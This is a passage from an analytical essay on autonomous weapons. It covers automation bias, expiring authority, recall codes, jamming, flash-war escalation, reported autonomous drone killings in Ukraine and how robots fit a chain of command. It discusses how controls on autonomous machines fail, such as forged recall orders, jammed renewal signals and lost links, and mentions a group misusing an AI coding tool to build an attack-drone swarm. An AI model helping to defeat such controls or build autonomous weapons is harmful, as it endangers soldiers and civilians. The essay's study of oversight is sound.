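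The computer screens showed this correctly. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* reports that at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and read it correctly. The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The crew had reasons to expect an attack, since an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend.

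*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. This doesn't quite fit Fogarty's account, because people who distrust a display know what it shows and decide against it, while the officers on Vincennes seem to have believed that the display supported them.

Teaching the Vincennes crew to trust Aegis more would not have helped, because they misread it. A separate alert that the aircraft was climbing might have helped, if anyone had noticed it among everything else. Vincennes is also a reason not to assume that returning a decision to a person makes it safer. The Patriot operators accepted a machine's mistake, but the officers on Vincennes made their own, under the kind of pressure that a losing force would face for hours.

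### What experiments show about trust

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

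People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, while people who know more understand its limits. People also changed their answers more often in harder rounds, which is discouraging for supervisors in a losing fight because much of what they see will be unclear.

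However, changing an answer isn't always a mistake. In the practice rounds, people got an average of 2.65 out of five right, barely better than tossing a coin, and taking advice may be sensible for someone who is guessing.

In the 2026 study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task as 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of cases and the public in 9.0 percent. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 percent and 45.1 percent. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

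Military education may reduce excessive trust without reducing excessive doubt. But the cadets took the test three years after the public did, and they were much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice compared with the public's 52 percent. The adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores but not for the three-year gap.

The figure for rejected advice is also doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but they seem to have included rounds in which the two agreed. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so cadets would have received advice about 524 times in total. Kahn and colleagues counted 516 cases, nearly all of them. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer may have been counted as rejecting the AI's advice.

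Paul Lushenko has studied attitudes to AI in the US military through a survey of cadets, conducted with Robert Sparrow, and an experiment in which service members compared AI systems that differed in several features. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work found that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. The findings are encouraging but limited, because they concern what people think about AI when they are not under pressure, and Patriot's operators might also have endorsed careful oversight if asked in 2002.

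Trusting a machine too much and doubting it too much both matter to an outnumbered force, though perhaps not equally. For a force under fire, the delay caused by supervision can do far more harm than the supervisor's mistaken refusals. Suppose a machine proposes 100 shots, of which 90 are right, and a supervisor stops eight of the ten bad ones but also nine of the good ones. The force fires 81 good shots instead of 90, a loss of a tenth. In the earlier Lanchester example, waiting for approval cut the rate of fire by four fifths.

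None of these experiments tests whether a supervisor has an independent way to find out the truth. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that as AI systems take over ranking and filtering information, people still formally make the decision, but they choose among options the system has already narrowed. Commanders may then judge the results using the same data that led to the decision. In April 2003, a second radar or a call to the aircraft's controllers might have revealed the Navy jet, but looking longer at the false track would not have.

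People can still stop a mistaken action if it unfolds slowly enough. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes an incident during the recent war with Iran, when American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship they believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias, which may be right, but it is unclear from the public account how the analyst used the AI.

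### The case for keeping a link

Schwencke (2026) argues in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether* that the United States has more than moral reasons to keep people supervising its machines. Several practical reasons support this view, even for someone who cares only about winning.

At the junction, a link would let the lieutenant tell the robots that a friendly convoy was coming up the road, that the bridge no longer mattered, or that they had counted one column twice. It would let a robot with a muddy camera use another robot's view. If a software fault made all twelve robots behave badly, the link would give somebody a chance to notice after the first one did. It would also be the easiest way to tell the robots that the fight was over.

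CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes the opposing point that the tether is the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, because every drone, ground robot and uncrewed boat depends on a continuous link to a human operator. An enemy with a good jammer can defeat all of them at once. Radio transmissions can also reveal where the lieutenant is. A force that builds its defence around the link may lose the link when it is needed most.

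The objection is strong against a robot that cannot function without a link, but much weaker against one that can act alone while listening for orders. A video feed might require a million bits a second, while an order to stop might fit in 100 bits. Sending those 100 bits over a full second, at the same power and in the same frequency band, gives each bit 10,000 times as much energy as a bit of video. In principle, a jammer must then be about 10,000 times as powerful, or about 100 times closer, to drown out the order. The robot can also receive the order without transmitting anything.

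A short message of this kind could still get through long after the video has failed. But once the video is gone, the lieutenant may be able to stop the robots without knowing whether to. The narrow link is therefore much more useful for orders based on what the lieutenant already knows, such as a ceasefire or the convoy's arrival, than for judging a particular shot.

An army still has good reason to keep a communications link with its robots, and to make it as simple as possible, but it cannot rely on the link as the only limit on what they do. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if a person supervises an autonomous drone fleet but cannot intervene in real time. Control can still be meaningful if the person set suitable limits on the drones beforehand and their authority to act ends automatically.

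### How a machine's authority ends

Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* summarises an argument by David Petraeus, a retired US general, and Isaac Flanagan that commanders will have to shift from controlling systems in battle to programming them in advance. Commanders would have to set geographic boundaries, time limits, target criteria and abort conditions, and plan for the loss of communications.

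| How authority ends | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry by time | A clock | Authority runs out in the middle of an attack |
| Expiry by place | The robot knowing where it is | False navigation signals shift the boundary |
| Recall | A link, and proof that the order is genuine | The order never arrives, or the enemy forges it |
| Self-deactivation | The robot detecting its own fault | A faulty sensor reports that all is well |
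| Restored communications | A person ready to take over | The person does not know what has happened |
| Ceasefire or surrender | News of it reaching the robot, or the robot recognising it | The robot keeps firing |

A time limit on a robot's authority to fire is the most dependable kind of limit, because a clock inside the robot needs no signal from outside. A 1907 treaty applies the same idea to drifting contact mines, banning them unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. But unlike a mine, a robot may be protecting soldiers when its time runs out. If its authority expires at 6:00 a.m. and an attack begins at 5:55, the soldiers beside it lose their cover after five minutes. An enemy who learns the expiry time can also delay the attack until then.

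Expiry by place suits a robot that moves, but jamming can cut off satellite navigation along with the radio. The robot must then estimate its position from its own movement, and errors build up. If the estimate drifts by 2 percent of the distance travelled, a robot that has driven five kilometres may be 100 metres from its calculated position, possibly on the wrong side of the bridge.

A recall order must be hard to forge, or an enemy could send the robots home. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) proposes borrowing safeguards from nuclear command, including cryptographic checks that an order is genuine and limits on how much of a force any one part of the network can reach. If all twelve robots shared one code, an enemy who captured one robot might be able to recall the other eleven. Separate codes would prevent that, but the lieutenant would have to send twelve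 orders over a link that may be open for only a few seconds.

Self-deactivation is best for faults the robot can measure, such as conflicting images from two cameras or a gun that no longer points where the software aims it. Even then, switching off is not always the safest action, because a disabled robot may block the road or the enemy may capture it. It may be better for the robot to stop firing but still move to cover.

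When communications return, the person at the other end has been out of the fight and needs time to catch up. Hawley notes that operators who have had little involvement take longer to notice something abnormal and to regain control. If the lieutenant needs 30 seconds to understand each robot's position and recent actions, reviewing all twelve takes six minutes. During that time the robots might finish moves they had begun but start no new attacks. Old messages are also dangerous. An order to withdraw, sent at 2:00 and delivered at 2:40, may undo a defence that has since succeeded, so orders need a time after which the robots ignore them.

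INSS maintains that commanders must keep the ability to "initiate, monitor, intervene, redirect or terminate action" at every level. No one can guarantee all five abilities when communications are jammed. Termination is the easiest to preserve, because a timer can stop the robot without a signal from the commander.

### When the recall order cannot arrive

Suppose the lieutenant sends a recall and the robots do not receive it. If they were ordered to fight until recalled, they carry on until they reach another limit, run out of ammunition or are all destroyed. They stop when their permission lapses if they may fight only while the lieutenant keeps renewing it. American nuclear bombers used a version of the second arrangement in the Cold War. On an alert, they flew to a set point and turned back unless they received an order to go on.

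Permission to fight that expires unless people renew it is safer when the danger is an unwanted attack, but an enemy can switch off the defence by jamming the renewal signal. If permission lasts two minutes, the enemy has to jam for only two minutes before advancing. Six-hour permission lets the robots fight through a night attack, but they may also keep fighting for up to six hours after a ceasefire, or three hours on average if the ceasefire comes at a random moment in that period.

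Different permissions can lapse after different periods, since no single period solves this. Permission to shoot at people might lapse 20 minutes after the last contact, permission to shoot at vehicles that are firing might last two hours, and permission to move to cover might last until morning. The robots would then become less dangerous as their orders aged, but also less useful, and an enemy on foot could take advantage of the early lapse in permission to shoot at people.

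A robot that accepts only coded orders from its commander would reject a genuine ceasefire announcement from anyone else. People can make the same mistake. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer on the Philippine island of Lubang, kept fighting for 29 years after the Second World War ended because he thought leaflets announcing the surrender were an enemy trick. He was following a sensible rule, that only his own side could call him off, and he stopped only in 1974, when his former commander travelled to the island and relieved him of his orders in person.

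For an outnumbered force, its own surrender may matter more than the enemy's. Suppose the lieutenant and the thirty soldiers put down their weapons, but their robots, still in the trees and cut off by jamming, keep shooting at the soldiers who come forward to accept the surrender. The attackers could easily take this for treachery and kill their prisoners. The lieutenant can't call the robots off unless the attackers switch off the jammer, and they have reason to suspect that a request to do so is a trick to restore the defenders' communications.

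A prearranged signal that does not use radio, such as a coloured flare or a switch on each robot, would help. But the enemy can copy a flare, and the lieutenant can't safely reach the switch on a robot in a firefight. Any army that intends to let robots fight on alone needs to work this out beforehand, because otherwise using them may take away its soldiers' chance to surrender.

An enemy's surrender can be hard for a robot to recognise. A soldier with raised hands and no rifle is fairly easy to identify, at least in daylight. A wounded soldier lying beside a rifle is harder to judge, and so is a group in which two people have given up and a third is still shooting. If the robot holds fire only when it sees a clear sign of surrender, it will kill some people who were trying to give up. Holding fire whenever it is unsure will spare more of these people, but more robots will be lost.

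### Escalation between two fast machine forces

So far only one side's machines have been acting alone. When both sides' machines do, each can set off the other. Paul Scharre compares this danger to stock-market flash crashes. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sale started a fall in American share prices. They dropped by about 9 percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Each trading program followed its own rules, but no firm intended the result. Scharre fears a "flash war" in which weapons interact in the same way. Petraeus and Flanagan also warn that if one side's autonomous systems attack at machine speed, the other side's defences may respond in kind within minutes.

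This could happen between forces that both consider their rules moderate. Suppose side A's machines answer each incoming shot with an average of a shots, and side B's answer with b. Each round trip then multiplies the volume of fire by ab. If A answers with 0.9 shots and B with 1.2, the product is 1.08, so the exchange grows even though A's rule was meant to make it die down. If each round trip takes four seconds, the volume doubles in about 36 seconds and is roughly 100 times greater after four minutes. If both sides answer with 1.5 shots, it is nearly 300 times greater after 28 seconds.

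A person who needs 30 seconds to react could stop the exchange while it was still small in the first case, but would be too late in the second. Side A could not discover the danger by testing its own weapons, because the result also depends on b, which side B keeps secret.

Nobody can halt both sides as an exchange halts trading, but one side can interrupt the cycle, for example by allowing its machines only a fixed number of shots before a person has to renew permission. Its machines then stop firing, but the enemy may keep shooting, and pausing is most dangerous for an outnumbered force. The comparison with markets is also imperfect because an exchange of fire slows as ammunition runs out and robots are destroyed, which has no close parallel in electronic trading.

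*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. China, the United States and American allies all had widespread AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and some changed the settings to signal resolve. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND's researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wanted to calm things down.

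The game is useful for showing a mechanism that planners might overlook. The human players raised the level of autonomy to look determined, and this took away some of their ability to hold back later. But the game was an exploratory exercise with imagined weapons, so the machines' behaviour depended on the designers' assumptions. It gives no estimate of how often such escalation would happen. Real language models also escalated in Payne's later games, though that crisis was fictional too.

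The danger of escalation is probably greatest before a war begins, when two forces are watching each other at close range and a false alarm could start the shooting. At the junction, the enemy has already attacked with everything it brought, so the fighting has less room to escalate. A robot whose weapon reaches well beyond the junction is an exception, because a strike on the wrong side of a border could bring in forces that had stayed out of the fight.

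Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports that in September the United States proposed a way for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that might threaten national security. Officials would need at least several minutes to write, send and read such a message. It could keep one exchange of fire from leading to another, but it would probably arrive after the first was over.

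## What has been delegated in combat so far

In Ukraine, both armies use weapons that make some of the decisions pilots used to make. News reports tend to call all of these weapons autonomous, whether the machine found its own way to a place, flew the last few hundred metres to a target that a person had picked, or chose a target within an area. A machine that conducted a whole engagement would also decide whether to attack, wait or leave.

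In most strikes, people still make nearly all of these decisions. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike involves a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer preparing the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. That is three to six people for one small drone hitting one target. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, so machines that chose their own targets were rare.

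### Navigation and the final approach

Armies delegate navigation more readily than anything else. A jammer can block satellite positioning or feed a weapon a false location, so designers fit a camera and have software compare the ground below with stored images. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, notes that American Tomahawk missiles used a version of this method in the 1980s. The method now needs only an ordinary camera and a cheap computer. A person chooses the destination beforehand, and the software works out where the weapon is and which way to turn.

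The final approach is harder because the target may move. A pilot steers a first-person-view drone by live video, but as the drone descends, hills and buildings start to block the signal, and the enemy often puts jammers beside likely targets. If the link fails when the drone is 300 metres from a truck and flying at 100 kilometres an hour, the drone needs about 11 seconds to arrive. In that time, a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 110 metres. An unguided drone would miss, but software that has locked on to the truck's image can keep steering the drone towards it.

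Lock-on delegates real but limited authority. The pilot chooses a target, such as a truck, and the software then controls the attack for a few seconds. It would probably not detect the driver jumping out with raised hands. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes lock-on as the only attack role in which either side had used machine vision at scale by August 2026.

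Ukraine's security service described a longer handover after its drones attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025. It said that when some drones lost their signal, software flew them along routes people had planned. This "finish the task" type of lost-link rule suited parked aircraft, which could not move or take cover.

### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had once let drones choose whom to kill, and Ars Technica covered the story the same month. In a test about two years earlier, ten quadcopter drones flew to the front near Bakhmut in "Terminator mode", set to destroy whatever they met. They sent back no video. Two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), though other accounts say at least two. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who disclosed the test, said that "everything it sees will be killed" (AVBrief,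 *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*).

Nearly everything known about the test, including the number of drones, the absence of human control and the deaths, comes only from Kokhanovskyy. He supplies drone technology and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably never will, since its official position is that it does not field such weapons. The earlier Small Wars Journal note said that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, although the manufacturer was the source of the claim. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) more carefully said that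 a weapons producer "claims" they happened.

The deaths are the weakest part of the account because nobody saw them happen. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, according to the developers, destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers were found afterwards where the drones had been operating. Artillery and piloted drones were also killing people on that front, so the bodies alone do not establish what killed them.

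The date is also uncertain. Сизов places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, while Mako dates it to around mid-2024. But Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking the next town, Chasiv Yar. Both accounts could be right if the test took place during a local counter-attack. Otherwise, it is unclear whether the Ukrainians who launched the drones were advancing or defending, which matters when assessing a machine that took over a decision.

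If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the drones chose their targets only in a limited sense. People picked the area and assumed that everyone in it was an enemy. The software had to detect things and fly into them, and nothing in the description suggests that it tried to distinguish soldiers from farmers, or fighting soldiers from surrendering ones. The Navy's CAPTOR mine also depended on where people put it for safety, but a field outside a town is much harder to keep clear of civilians than the deep ocean.

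Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test, according to AVBrief. It is unclear from public accounts whether the reason was policy, cost or disappointing results. Whether two deaths from ten drones is a good result depends on how many soldiers were there.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats New Scientist's headline, and "first" is also open to doubt. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters the year before, and described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while acting alone. Neither candidate for the first such killing is supported by good evidence.

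### V2U and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Russia's best-known attempt at a drone that picks its own targets is the V2U, a small winged attack drone. In a description published in June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. It runs on a Jetson Orin, a computer module that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and cameras. The description is mainly evidence of what the V2U could do. Before July 2026, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), nobody had reported a death from a Russian drone that chose its own target.

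The first reported deaths came from a different and cheaper aircraft, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS report, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths.

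The evidence is much better than for the Bakhmut test because investigators had wreckage. According to Meduza, the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside the drones. Ukrainian officials said the module from the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it used to stay on course and the code listing the kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

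The case that the drone selects its own targets depends mostly on its code, which only the Ukrainian side is known to have examined. A drone without an antenna has no pilot, but it might still be flying to a fixed point entered before launch. The Jetson Orin computer can be used to match terrain images as well as to pick targets. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence has also found one in a new Russian cruise missile, where it might be doing only navigation. New York Times reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, which had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report, seems right to present the finding as Ukraine's view, though a well-supported one.

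On that view, an operator sent the drone to a particular petrol station. As it got close, the software searched for propane tanks, which it had been trained to attack. The drone then failed to get round a building beside the station and blew up there.

The immediate cause of the three deaths was therefore a navigation error, not the software's choice of target. The same kind of error could have happened to a drone that had no ability to choose targets. Autonomy still mattered, because nobody was watching live video from the drone. A pilot doing so might have seen the building in time, or seen people nearby and turned away.

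In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks who intended the deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The same is true of an artillery crew that shells a petrol station. People chose to attack a place in a city where civilians buy fuel, and trained the software to look for tanks of explosive gas. The drone might have killed more people if it had worked perfectly.

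Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, according to Ukraine. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has acknowledged that Ukraine is also testing target-selecting software in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from the Ukrainian tests.

### Whether anyone has fielded full autonomy

Bondar and Matt Mande, her co-author at CSIS, write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy aboard the drone. But in the next sentence they call the V2U "fully autonomous", and later they say Russia is "already fielding" such systems in Ukraine and gaining experience with each use.

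The statements conflict unless they use "autonomous" in two different senses. Bondar and Mande's standard for end-to-end autonomy is a system that takes a goal and works out the rest, including the route, the target and the method of attack. The Zaporizhzhia drone fell well short of that, because people gave it the site and the kinds of object to hit. But the American definition covers only selecting and engaging targets, and if the Ukrainian account is right, the drone met it when it picked a tank.

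The American definition is broad enough to cover much older weapons. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde points out that even a landmine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. A mine, a Molniya and a robot that decides whether to abandon a road junction could all count as autonomous, though they have very little in common.

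Russia also appears to be testing autonomous weapons more than fielding them. Meduza describes experiments, and developers were still working on more ambitious systems in 2026. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that a Russian group had used Anthropic's coding tool to try to build a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group's unfinished project doesn't establish what the Russian army has, but it is consistent with a capability still in trials. It seems that Russia has used weapons that select targets within narrow limits, and that there is no good public evidence of either side using a machine to run a whole engagement.

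### Ground robots

Ground robots have come closest to the situation at the junction, because they have held positions and faced surrendering soldiers. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered after drones and explosive-carrying ground robots attacked their position, with no Ukrainian infantry present. The brigade later said that one of its robots, armed with a heavy machine gun, had held a position for 45 days.

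People steered the machines in both cases. That fits the dependence on a radio link that CSIS describes, though software may help with driving or aiming. To surrender, the Russians held up a handwritten sign, which someone watching the video understood. The robots replaced soldiers on the battlefield, but people out of the enemy's reach still decided whether to hold, fire or accept a surrender.

The same is probably true of the position that, according to Ukraine's president, drones and ground robots captured without infantry in April 2026. The announcement did not establish that any robot had made a tactical decision. In September, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026), Fedorov launched a programme that aims to put a humanoid robot into combat within six months and to take a Russian position without infantry within a year.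 Ukraine had already claimed the second of these in April, so Fedorov may have a larger or more repeatable operation in mind.

### The war with Iran

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran adds little evidence about what has been delegated. American forces used AI to help with targeting, but Mako writes that under current American concepts a person keeps the final decision to attack. That describes how the forces are supposed to work, so it is weaker evidence of what they did on a particular night. The misidentified cargo on the Chinese ship doesn't provide the missing evidence, because an analyst was using the AI and people ordered the boarding.

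Machines are more likely to have made firing decisions in missile defence, since Aegis ships and Patriot batteries can fire automatically. But crews may not have used the automatic mode, and the Navy has usually kept a person involved in the decision. Until someone publishes records of individual engagements, the war is not evidence for or against letting machines decide.

### What drove each delegation

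| Case | What the machine decided | What people decided | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation by camera | Its position and course | The destination | Jamming |
| Final approach | How to follow a moving target | The target | Jamming and terrain |
| Test near Bakhmut (maker's account) | What to attack within an area | The area, and that everyone there was a target | Unclear, perhaps jamming |
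| Zaporizhzhia (Ukrainian account) | Which object at the site to attack | The site, and the kinds of target | Jamming |
| Ground robots | Little or nothing tactical | Where to go, when to fire, whether to stay | Shortage of soldiers |

Most of the decisions that have moved to machines so far did so because of jamming. A drone with no radio has no signal for the enemy to jam or detect, and it can fly beyond the range of any operator. However, nobody can call it back. The drones at Zaporizhzhia were launched without a link, rather than losing one during the fight, so nobody could recall them at any point after launch.

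So far, Ukraine has met its shortage of soldiers mainly by moving people away from danger, which is not the effect the early advocates expected the shortage to have. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* gives the motive in its title, but the army still has to find and train remote operators. Because every drone needs a pilot, the army may later delegate more decisions to machines, and Bondar and Mande regard software as the only way to remove that need. Ukraine already coordinates large numbers of drones with software called Delta, and Russia has begun building an equivalent called Svod, but coordinating drones is not the same as deciding what they attack.

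Speed, which was central to Adams's argument in 2001, explains almost none of these cases. A petrol station does not move, so Russia did not need to approve an attack on it quickly. A pilot can track a truck for 11 seconds as long as the video works. Speed is still a good explanation for automatic missile defences, but those came into service decades before the war in Ukraine.

When people let a weapon choose its target in these cases, they did so before launch, either by setting a mode or by giving standing permission. No software gave a weapon more authority because its side was losing. In Libya, the drones were chasing a retreating enemy, if the UN panel was right. Russia was attacking Zaporizhzhia at a time it had chosen when its drone killed the three people there.

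There is some support for the weaker claim that a country that fears defeat may accept weapons it would otherwise refuse. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* treats survival as one side of the question. But even that link is loose. Ukraine was still short of soldiers and under attack in June 2026, but it was regaining more positions than it was losing for the first time since 2023, according to an Institute for the Study of War analysis that Сизов cites. Fedorov disclosed the Crimean tests the following month, so bad odds in a particular fight cannot explain them.

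Some cases may have gone unnoticed. Mako points out that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to reconstruct an attack or assign responsibility for it. Ukraine could show reporters the computers inside Russia's drones partly because some of the drones had failed to explode. If a robot were cut off, outnumbered and then destroyed, its commander might never learn whether it had followed its last order or made its own decision.

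## Robots in the chain of command

Before an army can judge what a robot did while cut off, it has to decide what role the robot has in its unit. The robot may be a weapon, a subordinate that chooses how to carry out an order, a coordinator of other machines, or a source of orders to people.

Suppose the lieutenant now has 20 autonomous vehicles. Ten are armed, six carry only sensors, and four carry ammunition and wounded soldiers. The vehicles are in a village with nine soldiers under a sergeant, while the lieutenant and the rest of the platoon are on a ridge a kilometre behind. An enemy company of about 120 soldiers attacks the village and jams the long-range radio, so the lieutenant cannot reach the sergeant or the vehicles. The vehicles can still exchange short messages with one another, and the sergeant can direct them by plugging a tablet into the nearest one.

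| Role of the vehicle | What people decide | What the lieutenant must settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Each target or group of targets | Who may fire it, and at what |
| Subordinate | The aim and the limits | What it may do to reach the aim |
| Coordinator | Which machines belong to the group | Which vehicle coordinates, and what replaces it |
| Source of orders to people | Whether to follow them | Whether soldiers have any duty to follow them |

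*Mission Command on Semi-Automatic* (Hennig, Schwartz and Bailey, 2017) describes three ways of directing a machine. In "command by directive", a person controls every step, often with a joystick. In "command by plan", the person sets waypoints and the software finds a route between them. In "command by intent", the person gives only an objective, such as securing an area. A vehicle controlled by joystick is a weapon or a tool, and it becomes something like a subordinate only when it works from intent.

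### Who commands when the radio fails

The US Army's command policy reserves command for "members of the United States Armed Forces holding military grade", in the older wording reproduced in NCO History's *AR 600-20, Army Command Policy*. It defines a commander as a commissioned or warrant officer. A robotic vehicle holds no grade, so it cannot assume command, however well it plans. The Army issued a new edition, *AR 600–20* (2026), in April, and there is no public sign that it allows machines to command.

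The lieutenant therefore still leads the platoon, under the captain of the lieutenant's own company. Losing radio contact does not remove either of them from command. The sergeant leads the nine soldiers in the village, but it is less clear that the sergeant may direct all 20 vehicles, so the lieutenant's order has to grant that authority.

Militaries have detailed rules for replacing human commanders. The U.S. Army's regulation has separate paragraphs on the death of a commander, the absence of all officers, and emergency command. An old Army training text, *Assume Acting Commander Duties*, lets a senior sergeant take temporary command if no officer is left, but forbids changes to standing orders except in urgent cases. *Authority of an officer who succeeds to command*, the U.S. Navy's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a successor the same authority and responsibility as their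 predecessor, but bars anyone filling in during a temporary absence from changing the organisation.

A successor who takes over a platoon with robots needs the means to control them as well as the authority to command. If only the lieutenant's tablet holds the codes and the lieutenant dies, the next in line takes command at once but cannot move the vehicles. The vehicles could instead store a list of successors, each with a separate code.

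A vehicle can't tell from a list of successors whether the lieutenant is dead or merely out of reach. Suppose the sergeant takes over and orders ten vehicles back to a stream. Fifteen minutes later the lieutenant, who is alive, gets a message through telling them to hold the village. If the vehicles always follow the senior person, they will turn round in the open. It would be safer for them to follow the sergeant until the lieutenant has seen the sergeant's orders and formally taken back control. They should, however, accept an order to cease fire from anybody on the list.

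If everyone in the village dies, nobody there commands the vehicles. The rule for acting commanders is then a good model for the software, which would keep following the existing orders without changing them.

### Mission command and the limits nobody states

In mission command, superiors set the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. The style developed in the nineteenth-century Prussian army because battles had become too large and fast for one general to direct. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) largely credits Helmuth von Moltke, who issued general directives and expected subordinates to think for themselves. Knowing the commander's intent allows a subordinate to act sensibly after the plan has failed. If a squad is holding a bridge so that a convoy can cross, and the convoy takes another road, a good sergeant will see that the squad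 no longer needs to hold the bridge.

The US Army rewrote its doctrine on mission command in 2019, partly because soldiers doubted that their superiors meant it. General Townsend, who then led the Army's training command, said that many found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. The new doctrine's seven principles are competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

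*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending mission command to machines. People would set the intent and the limits, and the machine would act within them without constant supervision. The paper takes its assessment of the seven principles of mission command from a 2020 paper by Robert Bunker. Bunker judged that competence and risk acceptance apply to machines, that trust does not, and that the other four apply in some circumstances. The Association of the U.S. Army, which published Bunker's paper, quotes his view that machines do not understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice".

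The rating for risk acceptance seems too generous. Software can calculate a risk, but if an armed vehicle leaves too early, the nine soldiers beside it suffer the consequences. The ratings for intent and orders may now be too low, since language models can process orders given in ordinary words. On trust, Hepworth and colleagues reply that a commander can still have confidence in a machine that has performed well in tests. Trust in the commander matters less. A sergeant takes risks partly trusting the lieutenant to stand by the decision afterwards, but a vehicle doesn't need that assurance.

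| What a good sergeant can do | Can a machine match it? | What the lieutenant must write down |
|---|---|---|
| Infer limits that nobody stated | Partly, and not reliably | Boundaries, priorities, and a default for surprises |
| Question an order | Yes, if somebody can answer | When it must ask, and what it does if no answer comes |
| Face punishment | No | Which person answers for each decision |

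The journal article *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes John Boyd, the US Air Force strategist who described the observe-orient-decide-act loop, as saying that the secret of the German system lay in "what's unstated". Officers who had trained together for years could leave most things out of an order.

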